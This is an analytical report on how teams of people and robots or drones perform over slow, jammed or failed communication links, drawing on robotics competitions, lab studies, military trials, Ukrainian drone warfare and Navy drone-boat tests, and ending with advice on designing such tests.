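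Simulating a movement before the robot carried it out was the only interface technique with a statistically significant advantage. Well-trained teams that did this were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks as those that didn't. It worked during blackouts because the slow link could still carry the angles of the robot's joints. The display used these angles to draw the robot's current pose inside the last 3D scan, often beside a "ghost" showing its pose when it took that scan.

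This method also caused errors when the scan no longer matched the robot's surroundings. Some robots made a grasping motion when the valve was beside the hand, not in it. Boston Engineering recommends making clear which data are known and which are estimated. A drone crew's map could do this by drawing the last reported position as a solid symbol and the predicted one as an outline that grows with time.

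IWL, by contrast, inferred that the more successful robots were more autonomous because they tended to use the least data. But a team can also use less data by showing its operators a simulated robot, without letting the real one make more decisions. The evaluators' conclusion has better support because they examined control methods as well as data use.

Hardware also affected the results. Robots that could stand without actively balancing took four of the top five places. They completed the door task every time, compared with 80% for the others, and a team lost ten minutes when its robot fell. The competition can't show how much of a team's success came from its division of work.

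Operators also caused many of the failures. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected reports from the teams for *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* and found that all of the top six had made major operator errors, each leading to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. Trying to work quickly contributed to these errors.

Atkeson, Babu and colleagues report in *No Falls, No Resets* (2015) that their team avoided falls in the DARPA Robotics Challenge partly because its software stopped the robot when it detected a dangerous loss of balance. A human supervisor could then intervene remotely. This division of work suits a slow link because the machine reacts immediately and the person has time to find a solution. However, the command link never failed during the competition. If it had, a stopped robot might have had to wait for it to return.

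### Search robots with and without an operator

The DARPA Subterranean Challenge, which ended in 2021, had robot teams search tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces for objects such as backpacks and mannequins. Robinson and colleagues adapted it to measure what an operator adds. They ran 16 missions. Four were one-hour cave runs that all had an operator, so the comparison comes from the other 12, which were 30-minute runs on an outdoor test site.

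Two expert operators each searched three courses, first with full control of three or four ground robots and then with the robots exploring by themselves. Each course contained 16 objects. Even in the autonomous runs, the operator had to confirm the robots' reports because the detectors raised so many false alarms.

| Course and operator | Objects scored with operator control | Objects scored with autonomous exploration |
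|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first operator | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second operator | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first operator | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second operator | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first operator | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second operator | 16 | 16 |
| Total out of 96 | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues report an autonomous total of 81, which appears to include two objects scored after time ran out. Most of the gap comes from one pair of missions, in which a narrow passage kept the autonomous robots out of part of the course. A paired t-test on the six differences gives a p-value of about 0.17, so the scores alone are weak evidence of a general advantage.

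A person can help when robots stop exploring, as they did at the narrow passage. An operator said a little manual driving or a couple of waypoints would probably have got them exploring again. On course 1, one operator's robots found 15 objects in 18.5 minutes, while robots exploring alone took just over 27 minutes. Operators also sent robots to promising areas, and the teams they controlled covered about 11% more ground.

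Intervention didn't always help. On course 3, the second operator's robots found all 16 objects nearly four minutes sooner when they explored alone. One operator described an earlier cave run in which people who distrusted the robots took control and caused rollovers that damaged the hardware. Operators found controlling the robots significantly more demanding than watching them.

Robinson and colleagues warn that operators can add a delay of 30 to 70 seconds to the choice of a robot's next action. The figure seems to come from how quickly operators handled reports of objects. When they had full control of the robots, they took an average of 35 seconds longer to look at a report than in the autonomous runs, and another 70 seconds longer to submit it. They were busy directing the robots, but they had also searched the same course before each autonomous run, which probably made the reports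 from that run easier to judge. The experiment therefore doesn't directly measure how long a robot waited for its next instruction.

The researchers placed communication relays around the courses in advance, so they didn't test a bad link. But how operators helped the robots suggests what might still work over one. Operators drove robots by joystick for only a small part of each mission. About 70% of the time, the robots worked in a mode where operators set tasks and priorities and the robots moved on their own. An operator can send a waypoint beyond a narrow passage in a tiny message that can arrive a few seconds late, but driving a robot through the passage by hand requires prompt video.

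### When novices and experts step in

The two operators in those missions each had about 100 runs of experience. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) studied 27 people with a wider range of skill: 11 novices, 11 with some knowledge of robotics and five with substantial experience. Each person watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels and could send it one waypoint in each. The researchers then continued the simulation to see how much ground the robot covered.

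Novices intervened significantly earlier than experienced operators, often when the robot might still have solved the problem itself. Experienced operators placed waypoints that led the robot away from the obstacle. Robots helped by novices did not cover a significantly different area from a robot working alone (p = 0.13), while robots helped by the other two groups covered more. Yet novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experts' 6.8.

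In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It made its only important mistake near the end, when it chose a long passage it had already explored, and few people noticed. Most had used their one waypoint earlier, when the robot didn't need help.

The comparison with autonomy is less certain than the p-values suggest. The published statistics imply only one robot-only run per tunnel, and the analysis treated each person's four attempts as separate observations. People also couldn't correct a bad waypoint, which they could do on a real mission.

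Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help. On a bad link, such requests would save people from judging a problem from old video. If the video is 30 seconds old, a robot that looks stuck may already be moving again. A waypoint with the condition "if you are still stuck" would then do less harm than one without it, but the robot would need to detect that it was stuck.

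### Advice, consent and veto

Instead of asking for help only when it is stuck, an agent can involve people in every decision. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, compared four arrangements. Forty-one people each supervised four simulated drones that looked for friendly, enemy and neutral targets during four five-minute missions, one for each arrangement:

- Under manual control, the drones found targets and the person labeled them.
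- With advice, the drones also suggested a label.
- With consent, the drones filled in the label and the person confirmed or changed it.
- With a veto, the drones confirmed their own labels and the person could correct them afterward.

| Arrangement | Targets correctly identified | Workload score | People who chose an unsafe convoy route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 84.3% | 61.2 | 4 of 41 |
| Advice | 85.0% | 60.8 | 0 of 41 |
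| Consent | 89.1% | 54.0 | 1 of 41 |
| Veto | 88.5% | 52.6 | 2 of 41 |

Consent and veto both improved accuracy and reduced workload, with no significant difference between them. But in each mission where the drones labeled targets, they got two wrong, and people left the most errors uncorrected when they had only a veto. The display may have contributed, because it moved the drones' decisions straight to a tab marked "solved". The differences in route choice are too small to show which arrangement led to better decisions.

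The drones' link worked perfectly, and a bad one would change these arrangements. With consent, a drone that can't reach its operator has to wait. With a veto, it continues, and during an outage nobody can correct it. Some systems give people a fixed time to object before the agent acts. If that time is W and the delay in each direction is d, the person has only

time to decide = W − 2d.

If the veto window is ten seconds and the delay is four seconds each way, the navigator has two seconds to decide. If the round-trip delay is longer than the window, a veto has no effect, although the screen may still offer it. The agent should therefore never treat silence as approval for an action that people can't reverse, such as a weapon launch. This rule doesn't apply to labeling a photograph, because people can correct a wrong label later.

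### Why takeovers get slower

A person who seldom has to act may also respond more slowly when the machine fails. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) tested this with 204 students in an air-traffic simulation. For half the students, software highlighted aircraft that might come too close to each other, and the student decided what to do. For the other half, the software changed an aircraft's altitude by itself. Over three half-hour sessions, both versions failed to handle the same six of 30 conflicts.

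Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts that the software missed. A drone flying at 200 knots covers about two-thirds of a nautical mile in that time. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of these conflicts they resolved (p = 0.14).

The usual explanation is that people who don't take part in a task follow it less closely, so they have to work out what is happening before they can act. Griffiths and colleagues didn't measure situation awareness, so their experiment can't confirm this. They found that people were less likely to resolve a missed conflict when their workload had risen above their own average. The odds fell by a factor of about 1.75 for each additional point of workload on a ten-point scale. An operator who gets control back just after an outage may also have a backlog of messages to read.

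Greater autonomy can still save time overall when the link is slow because, as in move-and-wait, each human decision adds a delay. Suppose a drone with little autonomy needs 20 decisions of two seconds each, while a more autonomous one needs two takeovers of 30 seconds each. On a perfect link, the totals are 40 and 60 seconds. With five seconds of link delay per decision or takeover, they rise to 140 and 70 seconds. The more autonomous drone needs less total time once the delay exceeds about 1.1 seconds.

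But each takeover now takes 35 seconds, compared with seven for a quick decision. A drone at 200 knots travels nearly two nautical miles in that time, so it has to request help well before it needs an answer. If it can't predict the problem that early, it needs a safe action it can take by itself, such as circling at an altitude the crew has already checked.

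## What have military trials and wartime use shown?

An armed force can report a successful trial because its vehicle drove well, even if the radio link failed and the crew lost track of the mission. Four claims need separate evidence: that the vehicle worked, that the link kept working, that the team performed well, and that the team recovered after something went wrong. If a drone loses contact for ten minutes and circles safely until contact returns, the vehicle has worked but the link has failed. If the crew then runs out of time for its last three targets, the team hasn't performed well either.

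Public accounts of trials and combat cover vehicles and communications links much more than teams, and hardly mention recovery. The table gives the evidence for six cases, beginning with TORVICE, a trial by Australia, Britain and the United States.

| Case | Vehicle worked | Link survived | Team performed | Team recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORVICE, 2023 | Officials announced success without figures | Tested, no result announced | No result announced | No result announced |
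| US Army simulated gunnery, 2020 | Yes, as software | Not tested | Crews qualified in 58 of 120 engagements | Not tested |
| US Army live gunnery, 2020 | Partly, with technical problems | No information | Crews qualified in 23 of 28 engagements | Not tested |
| One Ukrainian team's hand-flown drones, 2024–25 | About a quarter could not take off | Jamming and interference ended about 37% of flights | 43% of flights hit the target | Workarounds, but no figures |
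| Ukrainian drones with automated final guidance | 70–80% success, according to interviews | Not needed for the last stretch | Not separated from the vehicle's success | A design feature, but no figures |
| US Navy drone boats, August 2025 | No fault reported | No, for almost an hour | Operations stopped | No evidence |

### The TORVICE trial

TORVICE stands for Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in Contested Environments. The three countries ran it under AUKUS, their security partnership, at the Cultana Training Area in South Australia from September 4 to October 5, 2023. Savage (2024), reporting for the defense publisher Janes, identified five vehicles. Britain sent two Vikings, six-wheeled robots that can carry up to 750 kilograms. The US sent a Jeep and two Ford Raptors with an autonomy system from the US Army.

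According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024), the vehicles played the part of missile launchers and other uncrewed vehicles on long-range strike missions, although they carried no weapons. Australian Defence Magazine's *Australia hosts AUKUS autonomy trial* adds that their missions included route reconnaissance. Australian scientists attacked them in three ways, each of which can harm a different part of a team:

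- Electronic warfare, such as jamming, can cut the link while the vehicle itself works perfectly.
- Lasers, presumably aimed at cameras and other optical sensors, can blind a vehicle that still has a good link.
- Attacks on position, navigation and timing, such as false satellite signals, can leave the vehicle moving and the link working while everyone has the wrong position.

The Australian Department of Defence (2024) said the trial tested whether the vehicles could complete their missions and stay connected to the network. It also announced that the three countries had "successfully demonstrated the integration of advanced autonomy and artificial intelligence". That statement is about combining the technology and doesn't show whether a Viking finished its route under jamming.

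None of the official announcements gives a performance figure, such as the share of missions completed, the length of the outages or the number of times a person took over. Officials also did not disclose how many people supervised the vehicles or what those people could see. Breaking Defense's *AUKUS nations take aim at robotic ground vehicles* noted that the US statement did not identify the types of vehicle.

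Some of this secrecy is justified, because the stated aim was to find and fix vulnerabilities, and a list of them would help an enemy. The missing figures are therefore not evidence that the vehicles failed. TORVICE shows that three governments thought it worth testing whether a team of people and vehicles can work through these attacks, but it gives outsiders no reason to believe that one can.

### The US Army's robotic combat vehicles

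The Army has published far more about its own experiments with armed robotic vehicles, but these did not test the effects of a bad link. In *Team Trust Metrics—Wingman Simulation Study*, Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2020) had pairs of cadets from the US Military Academy operate a simulated robotic vehicle on a virtual gunnery range. One cadet drove and the other fired. A retired Army master gunner from the research team played their commander, and the remaining two crew roles were simulated.

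After five minutes of instruction and a practice run, each pair completed two exercises of five engagements. Targets stayed in view for 100 seconds in the first exercise and for the Army's standard 50 seconds in the second. The analysis covered 12 pairs. Each engagement was worth up to 100 points, and a crew needed 70 to qualify.

The average score was 61 in the first exercise and 65 in the second, which allowed half the time. The difference was not significant (p = 0.61). Crews qualified in 27 of 60 engagements in the first and 31 of 60 in the second. Halving the time must have made the task harder, but every pair did the easier exercise first, so practice probably hid the effect. On the opening engagement, pairs took an average of 49 seconds to hit a target in the first exercise and 28 seconds in the second. They also rated the second exercise as less mentally demanding.

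The main purpose was to try out measures of trust and cohesion, and several of these have problems:

- **Trust.** In the second exercise, pairs that hit targets sooner tended to trust the weapon's autonomy more (r = −0.63). Success may have produced the trust, or trusting cadets may have used the autonomy better. The published p-value is 0.060, although a correlation of this size in 12 pairs should give about 0.03.
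- **Cohesion.** The researchers took positive correlations between questionnaire answers as a sign that teammates were cohesive. But they correlated the answers separately for drivers and for gunners. This shows that a driver who felt ready also tended to feel confident, not that a driver and gunner in the same pair agreed with each other.
- **Wrist sensors.** Software tried to work out from three seconds of sensor data whether a cadet was engaging a target. The best version was right 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It used only the movement of the gunner's wrist along one axis, so it may have detected someone handling a controller instead of a change in their mental state.

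These results are of little use for monitoring a crew during an outage. Nobody interrupted communications in the simulation, so it can't show how trust or cohesion changes when a vehicle stops responding.

In 2020 the Army also ran an experiment with real vehicles at Fort Carson, Colorado, described in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022). Soldiers controlled the robotic vehicles from inside modified armored vehicles. Four robotic-vehicle crews each fired live ammunition in seven engagements.

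| Crew | Engagements with a qualifying score | Total out of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 689 |
| 6 | 7 | 685 |
| 4 | 6 | 600 |
| 7 | 3 | 299 |

(The paper prints crew 3's total as 684, but its scores add up to 689, and the published average of 568.3 also fits 689.)

Three of the four crews did very well, but the soldiers chose to do many tasks by hand, so their performance is little evidence of how well the autonomy worked. On a scale of 1 to 7, drivers gave the vehicle 1.57 for trustworthiness and 1.43 for its autonomous capability. Gunners gave it 3.50 and 2.00. All four scores are below the neutral score of 4. The cadets in the simulator had rated their trust in the vehicle's driving above 5 out of 7, though they answered different questions and their vehicle couldn't injure anyone.

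Soldiers who distrusted the self-driving and drove by hand may have judged it correctly, because the vehicles had technical problems and a speed limit in autonomous mode. Gunners also rated the self-driving poorly, although they never used it, and Brewer and colleagues suggest that the drivers may have influenced them. If so, one person's bad experience with a communications link could also lower the trust of a teammate who had no trouble with it.

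The researchers also analyzed transcripts of four gunnery runs. Words about perception, such as "look" and "heard", generally made up 6% to 8% of what crews said, but only about 4% in the run with the lowest score. The researchers suggest that such words may indicate how well a team is working. But they had only four transcripts, and poor performance could easily have led the crew to use fewer of these words, since a crew that can't find its targets has less to say about what it sees.

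Brewer and colleagues attribute crew 7's low score to inexperience, slow identification of targets and slow firing. They mention faulty displays but not lost communications, and they didn't deliberately vary the link. Late video from the robotic vehicle would also make a crew slow to identify targets. Without a record of the link, readers can't tell how much of a low score was due to the crew and how much to the video it received.

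### Ukrainian drones under jamming

In Ukraine the interference is real enemy jamming, but nobody controls it or records it systematically. The best detailed count comes from *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025), which draws on statistics Jajcay kept for one team while serving as a volunteer in the Donbas region for six months in 2024 and 2025. The team flew first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that carry an explosive into their target. A pilot steers using goggles that show the drone's camera feed, while a navigator gives spoken directions. These drones had no autonomy, so the figures show how jamming affects people flying by hand.

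| What happened | Share of flights |
|---|---|
| The drone hit the intended target and exploded | 43% |
| Enemy jamming brought it down | 31% |
| The team's own side jammed it without warning | About 3% |
| Another drone interfered with its signal | At least 3% |
| It hit the target but did not explode | About 10% |
| Everything else, such as dead batteries and crashes | About 10% |

The last row is the remainder, assuming the other categories don't overlap. Jamming and interference account for about 37% of flights, or two-thirds of the failures. If those flights had succeeded as often as the rest, the team's success rate would have been 43/63 = 68%. That estimate is probably too high, because troops are likely to put jammers near the targets they most want to protect, which may also be harder to hit for other reasons.

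People caused some of these losses. Up to a dozen drone teams shared a handful of frequencies, so a team sometimes waited half an hour for its turn. Infantry with portable jammers switched them on when they heard any drone, without checking whose it was. Commanders sometimes insisted on a flight when enemy jamming was almost certain. Better communication between units could have saved some of the drones without any change to the radios.

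The team declined many missions because of bad weather, technical faults or interference. When Jajcay counted these missions as failures, the success rate fell to between 20% and 30%. Judging by the two sets of figures, the team flew about 47% to 70% of the missions commanders requested. A crew can therefore raise its success rate per flight by refusing difficult missions.

Pilots had one way to cope with a lost signal. Hills and buildings often block the radio signal when a drone gets close to the ground, so a pilot could climb, point the drone at the target and let momentum carry it the rest of the way. This worked much less well against small targets such as doorways. Jajcay gives no figure for how often it succeeded.

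Crews can also use a failed flight to prepare for later ones. In *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025), a trainer from a special forces drone unit describes how the unit investigates when a pilot loses control ten minutes into a flight. Analysts review the frequencies, altitude and route, look for patterns over longer periods, and tell pilots which frequencies the Russian jammers don't cover.

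#### Keeping the link with a cable

Jamming has pushed both armies toward drones that unroll a fiber-optic cable behind them. Radio jamming can't affect the cable, and teams don't have to share frequencies. But a snagged cable can end the pilot's control permanently, whereas a lost radio signal may come back. These drones also can't safely circle a target or double back. Jajcay had no personal experience with them but met several operators who resisted using them.

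Cost and supply also limit the use of cable-controlled drones. According to the Kyiv Independent, the price of a 50-kilometer spool of cable rose from around $300 to around $2,500, while an entire radio-controlled drone can cost as little as $350. Ukraine relies on cable-controlled drones much less than Russia does. An officer quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) said in January that they made up no more than 15% of all drones along the front, though the share varied widely from place to place.

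Ukraine's defense ministry has since reported faster deliveries of fiber-optic drones. Ukraine delivered 92% of the previous year's total to the front in less than four months, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front*. At that pace, deliveries would nearly triple over a full year. These figures don't show how many of the drones reach their targets.

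#### Finishing without the link

Automated final guidance takes the opposite approach and allows for the drone losing its link near the target. According to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the US think tank CSIS, the pilot flies the drone to the area by hand, finds a target in the video and locks the software onto it. The software then tracks the target and steers the drone into it.

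Having the drone steer itself once the pilot has locked on works well against small jammers, which cover a radius of about 200 to 300 meters around a vehicle or position. If the pilot locks on from a kilometer away, the drone is already steering itself when it enters the jammed area. Self-steering also removes the effect of delay, which can reach two or three seconds. A vehicle moving at 80 kilometers an hour travels 44 to 67 meters in that time, and pilots flying simulated fighters already struggled with delays of 1.5 seconds.

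Long-range jammers can cut the link to a drone before the pilot has found a target. One guidance system, the VGI-9, has a "cruise control" that holds the drone's altitude, speed and direction while it crosses a jammed area, so that the pilot can resume control on the other side. This is the closest example in the Ukrainian accounts to a team recovering from an outage. But the description relies on what manufacturers told CSIS about how the feature is meant to work, and it doesn't show how often pilots regain control.

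People still choose the target and fly most of the route. Breaking Defense (2025), reporting on the same research, said the last 100 to 1,000 meters were automated. Of the nearly two million drones that Ukraine put on contract in 2024, only 10,000 definitely had AI guidance. That figure is out of date, as by July 2026 the commentary site Trench Art was describing AI final guidance as widely adopted. The division of work between people and AI has changed less. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Norwegian for "Jamming forces AI drones into being in Ukraine"), reported in June that people still flew the drones manually while neural networks recognized objects and steered the last part of the flight.

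In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. CSIS reports that the attack destroyed the positions, but people operated all the machines remotely. Because the operators had working links, the attack provides no evidence about what the robots could have done without those links.

### Why the success rates are hard to compare

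CSIS reports that automated guidance raises the success rate from about 10–20% to about 70–80%, but the other available figures make that gain look less certain.

| Drones and crews | Success rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Most small FPV drones, flown by hand | 10–15% | Interviews with frontline operators |
| Jajcay's team, including missions it declined | 20–30% | One team's records |
| Highly skilled operators, flying by hand | 30–50% | Interviews with frontline operators |
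| Jajcay's team, counting only missions it flew | 43% | One team's records |
| Drones with automated final guidance | 70–80% | Interviews with officials and manufacturers |

The size of the improvement depends on which row is the baseline. An increase from 10–20% to 70–80% makes success 3.5 to eight times as likely, though CSIS also describes the improvement as three to four times. Compared with the rate for highly skilled operators, success is only 1.4 to 2.7 times as likely, so the guidance may mainly help inexperienced pilots. That would still be valuable, since CSIS reports that people can learn to use the automated features in 30 minutes to a day, while Gosselin-Malo's trainer says that bringing a new pilot to beginner level takes at least three months.

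CSIS adds that crews with automated guidance need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This is nearly the same claim as the rise in success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, so it isn't separate confirmation. If each drone succeeds with probability p, a crew needs 1/p drones on average, which is 1.3 to 1.4 drones at 70–80% and five to ten at 10–20%.

The categories also differ in what counts as a success. Jajcay required the drone to hit the right target and explode. CSIS notes that automated drones aim for a "reasonable radius" and may not strike a tank's weak point. The success rate also depends on where counting starts. If 60% of drones get close enough to lock on and 75% of those hit, the success rate is 75% from lock-on but only 45% from takeoff.

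Crews, targets and jamming may also differ. Suppose hand-flown drones succeed 50% of the time in light jamming and 10% in heavy jamming, while guided drones succeed 60% and 40% of the time. If commanders send three-quarters of the hand-flown drones into heavy jamming but only a fifth of the guided ones, the overall success rates are 20% and 56%. If they sent half of each kind into heavy jamming, the rates would be 30% and 50%. The difference in missions therefore raises the apparent benefit of guidance from 20 percentage points to 36.

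Manufacturers' claims need particular care. The maker of one guidance kit told CSIS that the kit was accurate to about 90 centimeters, which is hard to reconcile with the "reasonable radius" that operators expect. A company's account of its own failure is more convincing. Skydio, a US drone maker, said that its older X2 drone struggled against Russian jamming in 2022 because it used fixed frequencies. The company had designed the X2 to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when jamming was rare where US forces were fighting. Skydio's claim that its newer X10D resists jamming and can navigate without GPS needs the same care as other manufacturers' claims.

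Success rates also go out of date as the enemy adapts. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* cites Ukrainian military data on GMLRS, a satellite-guided rocket. Almost 70% of these rockets hit their targets in 2022, but the share fell to roughly 30% over the next two years and was often only about 8% in 2025. Russia improved both its jamming and its ability to shoot the rockets down, and the data can't be used to separate the two effects. No crew steers these rockets after launch, but the decline shows that one year's success rate may be a poor guide to the next. The 70–80% figure for automated drones dates from early 2025.

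A fair comparison would randomly assign guided and hand-flown drones to similar crews and targets on the same days, and count every mission from the original request. An army at war has little reason to do this. The Ukrainian evidence makes it very plausible that automated guidance helps against local jamming, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much.

### Many machines on one link

US Navy tests in California in April 2025 revealed a different weakness, unrelated to jamming. The Navy was testing drone boats together with flying drones. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, connected the whole group but struggled with the amount of data needed to control so many vehicles. NDTV's *Starlink outage hitting US drone tests exposes Pentagon dependence on SpaceX*, which carries a Reuters investigation, quotes a Navy safety report on the tests: "Starlink reliance exposed limitations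 under multiple-vehicle load." The report also found problems with the radios and with another company's network system.

This kind of failure may not appear in a small trial. Suppose the boats share 60 megabits per second and each needs five for its video. That is enough for twelve boats, but with 24, each gets only half of what it needs, even though no equipment has broken. An operator might see frozen video from every boat and have no reason to suspect that the number of boats was the cause.

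Intermittent connections disrupted another series of Navy tests that summer. In August, a global Starlink outage cut off two dozen boats at once, leaving them adrift off the California coast and stopping operations for almost an hour, Jeans (2026) reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*. Navy officials realized that Starlink was a single point of failure.

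An average availability figure would not show this risk. If 24 boats have separate links that each fail independently 1% of the time, the operators will almost never lose contact with more than two or three boats at once. If all 24 share one link that fails 1% of the time, the average number of boats out of contact is still 0.24, but every failure cuts off the whole fleet. For a crew with a fixed amount of time, the shared link is much worse because no boats are left in contact to take over.

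The boats had no second link during the August outage, so even an excellent crew would have had to wait for the satellites. The hour of lost work therefore can't be used to judge how well the operators could recover. Drifting seemed safe that day, but in a busy shipping lane or near an enemy coast, the Navy could have lost the boats during an hour adrift.

Boats that could message each other directly might have stayed together and continued a simple task during the outage. But coordinating without a central connection is harder than steering one drone into one target. CSIS found in early 2025 that swarms that coordinate this way had only reached small-scale experiments in Ukraine, despite the constant jamming, and that drones able to communicate, decide and adapt as a group did not yet exist there.

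## How should a test be designed so that its result holds in the field?

The Ukrainian success rates are hard to interpret because commanders chose which drones flew which missions. In a planned test, the experimenter makes that choice, and so can separate the effect of a bad link from the effects of the crew and the target. But laboratories and test ranges leave out much of what makes the field difficult, so the experimenter also has to know what the test can't reproduce.

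### A test plan for the drone crew

Planning starts with choosing the tasks, because a delay that ruins hand flying may hardly affect a crew that sends altitudes and waypoints. The three-seat crew could have one task that can wait, such as photographing buildings, and one that can't, such as following a moving vehicle. Some missions should also require crews to send a message by an unusual route, since the Arizona State crews had trouble with that.

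The tester then varies one property of the link at a time.

| Property | Settings in a 40-minute mission |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | Good link throughout |
| Delay | 2 or 10 seconds each way |
| Random loss | 20% or 50% of messages |
| Outage length | Ten outages of one minute, or two of five minutes |
| Outage direction | To the drone only, from the drone only, or both |

Both outage lengths block the link for ten minutes in total, so the comparison isolates the length of the gaps. The plan needs 11 missions: one baseline, two delays, two levels of loss and six kinds of outage. Testing every combination would take 63 missions, or 42 hours of flying per crew. The shorter plan tests each problem separately, so it can miss cases where one makes another worse. With 50% loss, for example, a crew may have to send a command several times, and each failed attempt wastes far more time when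 a reply takes 20 seconds. The tester should therefore add one or two combinations that are likely in the field.

Without a baseline test on a good link, it is unclear whether jamming caused a failure. *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025) described a four-day trial in Alaska where five companies flew drones and radio prototypes against simulated jamming. Several struggled at first to hold targets and follow routes, partly because of the jamming and partly because the technology was less mature than expected. Flying the same routes without jamming would help separate the two causes.

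The tester also needs to know what the mixture of people and software contributes. Suppose three kinds of crew fly the same missions, with these average results:

| Crew | Targets on a good link | Targets with five-minute outages |
|---|---|---|
| Two people and a software pilot | 15 | 11 |
| Three people | 14 | 10 |
| Software alone | 12 | 12 |

The mixed crew and the all-human crew each lose four targets to the outages, so the software pilot is probably not the cause. Having people in the mixed crew adds three targets when the link is good and subtracts one during outages. The mixed crew would do better if the drone could continue alone whenever the link failed.

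Each crew should fly the missions in its own random order. The Army's simulated gunnery trial used a fixed order, so practice probably hid the effect of the shorter time limit. The outages should also start at random times, so crews can't prepare for them.

Before the first mission, the tester should write down which score will decide the result, what counts as recovery and what will trigger an alarm. Recovery could mean returning to 90% of the crew's own efficiency with a good link for two targets in a row. The alarm limit should come from separate flights by other crews with a good link. The entropy study instead took its limits from the failures themselves. Naming one main comparison avoids another problem in that study, which tested so many correlations that some would be significant by chance.

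The number of crews limits what the test can show, even if each crew photographs many targets. If outages lower scores by one standard deviation of the differences between crews' good-link and bad-link scores, a test with ten crews has about an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Detecting an effect half as large with the same probability takes about 34 crews. If all ten crews recover from an outage, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 26%.

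### What a success rate leaves out

Suppose two crews each photograph 12 of 15 targets despite a five-minute outage. In the first crew, the navigator had sent the next restrictions in advance, and the pilot worked through them. In the second, nobody noticed the outage, which happened to fall on a long flight between targets. Both crews have the same success rate, but only the first has a method it can use again.

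A framework from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, would distinguish between these crews. The framework, set out in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021), divides measures into capabilities, interactions and outcomes. The last column applies these categories to the drone crew.

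| Category | What it covers | Possible measures for the drone crew |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the team can do when it arrives at the test | Whether everyone knows the lost-link plan, and how many targets' instructions the pilot can store |
| Interactions | How members work together during the mission | Time to notice an outage, age of the map at each decision, and requests that reach the pilot through the navigator |
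| Outcomes | What results from the team's work | Targets photographed, time taken and aircraft lost |

Wojton and colleagues argue that testers can't identify a team's vulnerabilities from outcomes alone, because a team can succeed even when a person or machine on it performs poorly. They also want testers to assess people and machines in parallel. If testers examine a navigator's attention and judgment, they should also examine how the software processes information and makes decisions.

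The briefing lists about two dozen team measures, and its slides say the framework will show whether a team is effective in general, not just on the observed task. Sorting measures into categories can't guarantee that. Testers would still have to show, for instance, that crews that notice outages quickly also do better on tasks outside the test. CNAS (2025), a US think tank, likewise warns that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations. Using two dozen measures also makes false positives more likely, so testers should choose a few that match the failures they expect.

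### When the failure destroys the data

Suppose ten vehicles enter a jammed area. Six return, each with a log showing a score of 80. The other four are lost and score 0. The average of the returned logs is 80, but the true average is

(6 × 80 + 4 × 0) / 10 = 48.

The error can also reverse a comparison between designs. Suppose a more cautious design brings back all ten vehicles with a score of 60 each. Its average is higher across all flights (60 against 48) but lower if the tester counts only the returned logs (60 against 80). A tester should therefore list every planned flight before launch and account for each one afterward.

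Sometimes nobody knows what the lost vehicles achieved, though they may have sent back some photographs before they disappeared. If four of ten vehicles are lost and the other six average 80 out of 100, the average for all ten lies between 48, if the lost four achieved nothing, and 88, if they all had perfect scores. Publishing that range is more honest than guessing a single average.

A ground station's record has gaps during outages, when the crew was most likely to be in trouble, so the drone needs its own log of its position, its plan and every message it sent or received. At 10 kilobytes a second, a 40-minute mission produces 24 megabytes. That is easy to store aboard, but sending it over a 9,600-bit-per-second link would take more than five and a half hours. The software should save the log to permanent storage every second or so, because a crash can erase whatever is still in temporary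 memory. Radar or cameras on the range can provide a separate record of the flight if the drone burns.

Testers also need a log from the ground, including what each person's screen showed and what each person said. Without it, they can't tell whether a navigator ignored a warning or never received it.

To combine these logs, the tester has to put them on one clock. Suppose messages take two seconds in each direction, but the drone's clock is three seconds ahead of the ground's. Messages to the drone will appear to take five seconds, and its replies will appear to arrive one second before it sent them. If the delay is the same in both directions,

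clock difference = (5 − (−1)) / 2 = 3 seconds,

and the tester can correct for it. But if messages really take three seconds one way and one second the other, this formula gives a clock error of one second even when the clocks agree. A test of one-way faults can't assume equal delays.

It is safer to synchronize the clocks by cable before takeoff and compare them again after landing. A clock that drifts by 20 parts per million gains or loses 0.07 seconds an hour, which hardly affects measurements of human reaction time but does matter for network delays of a few milliseconds. Drones often set their clocks from satellite signals, so a test with GPS jamming or spoofing should either stop the clock from using those signals or record each correction to the clock.

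In the Alaska trial, one drone repeatedly failed to find its target while jammed and crashed into a hill, and another flew past its target and caught fire, Air Force Times reported. The official in charge said it was hard to know without analyzing the data why the drones had underperformed.

### What substitutes can still show

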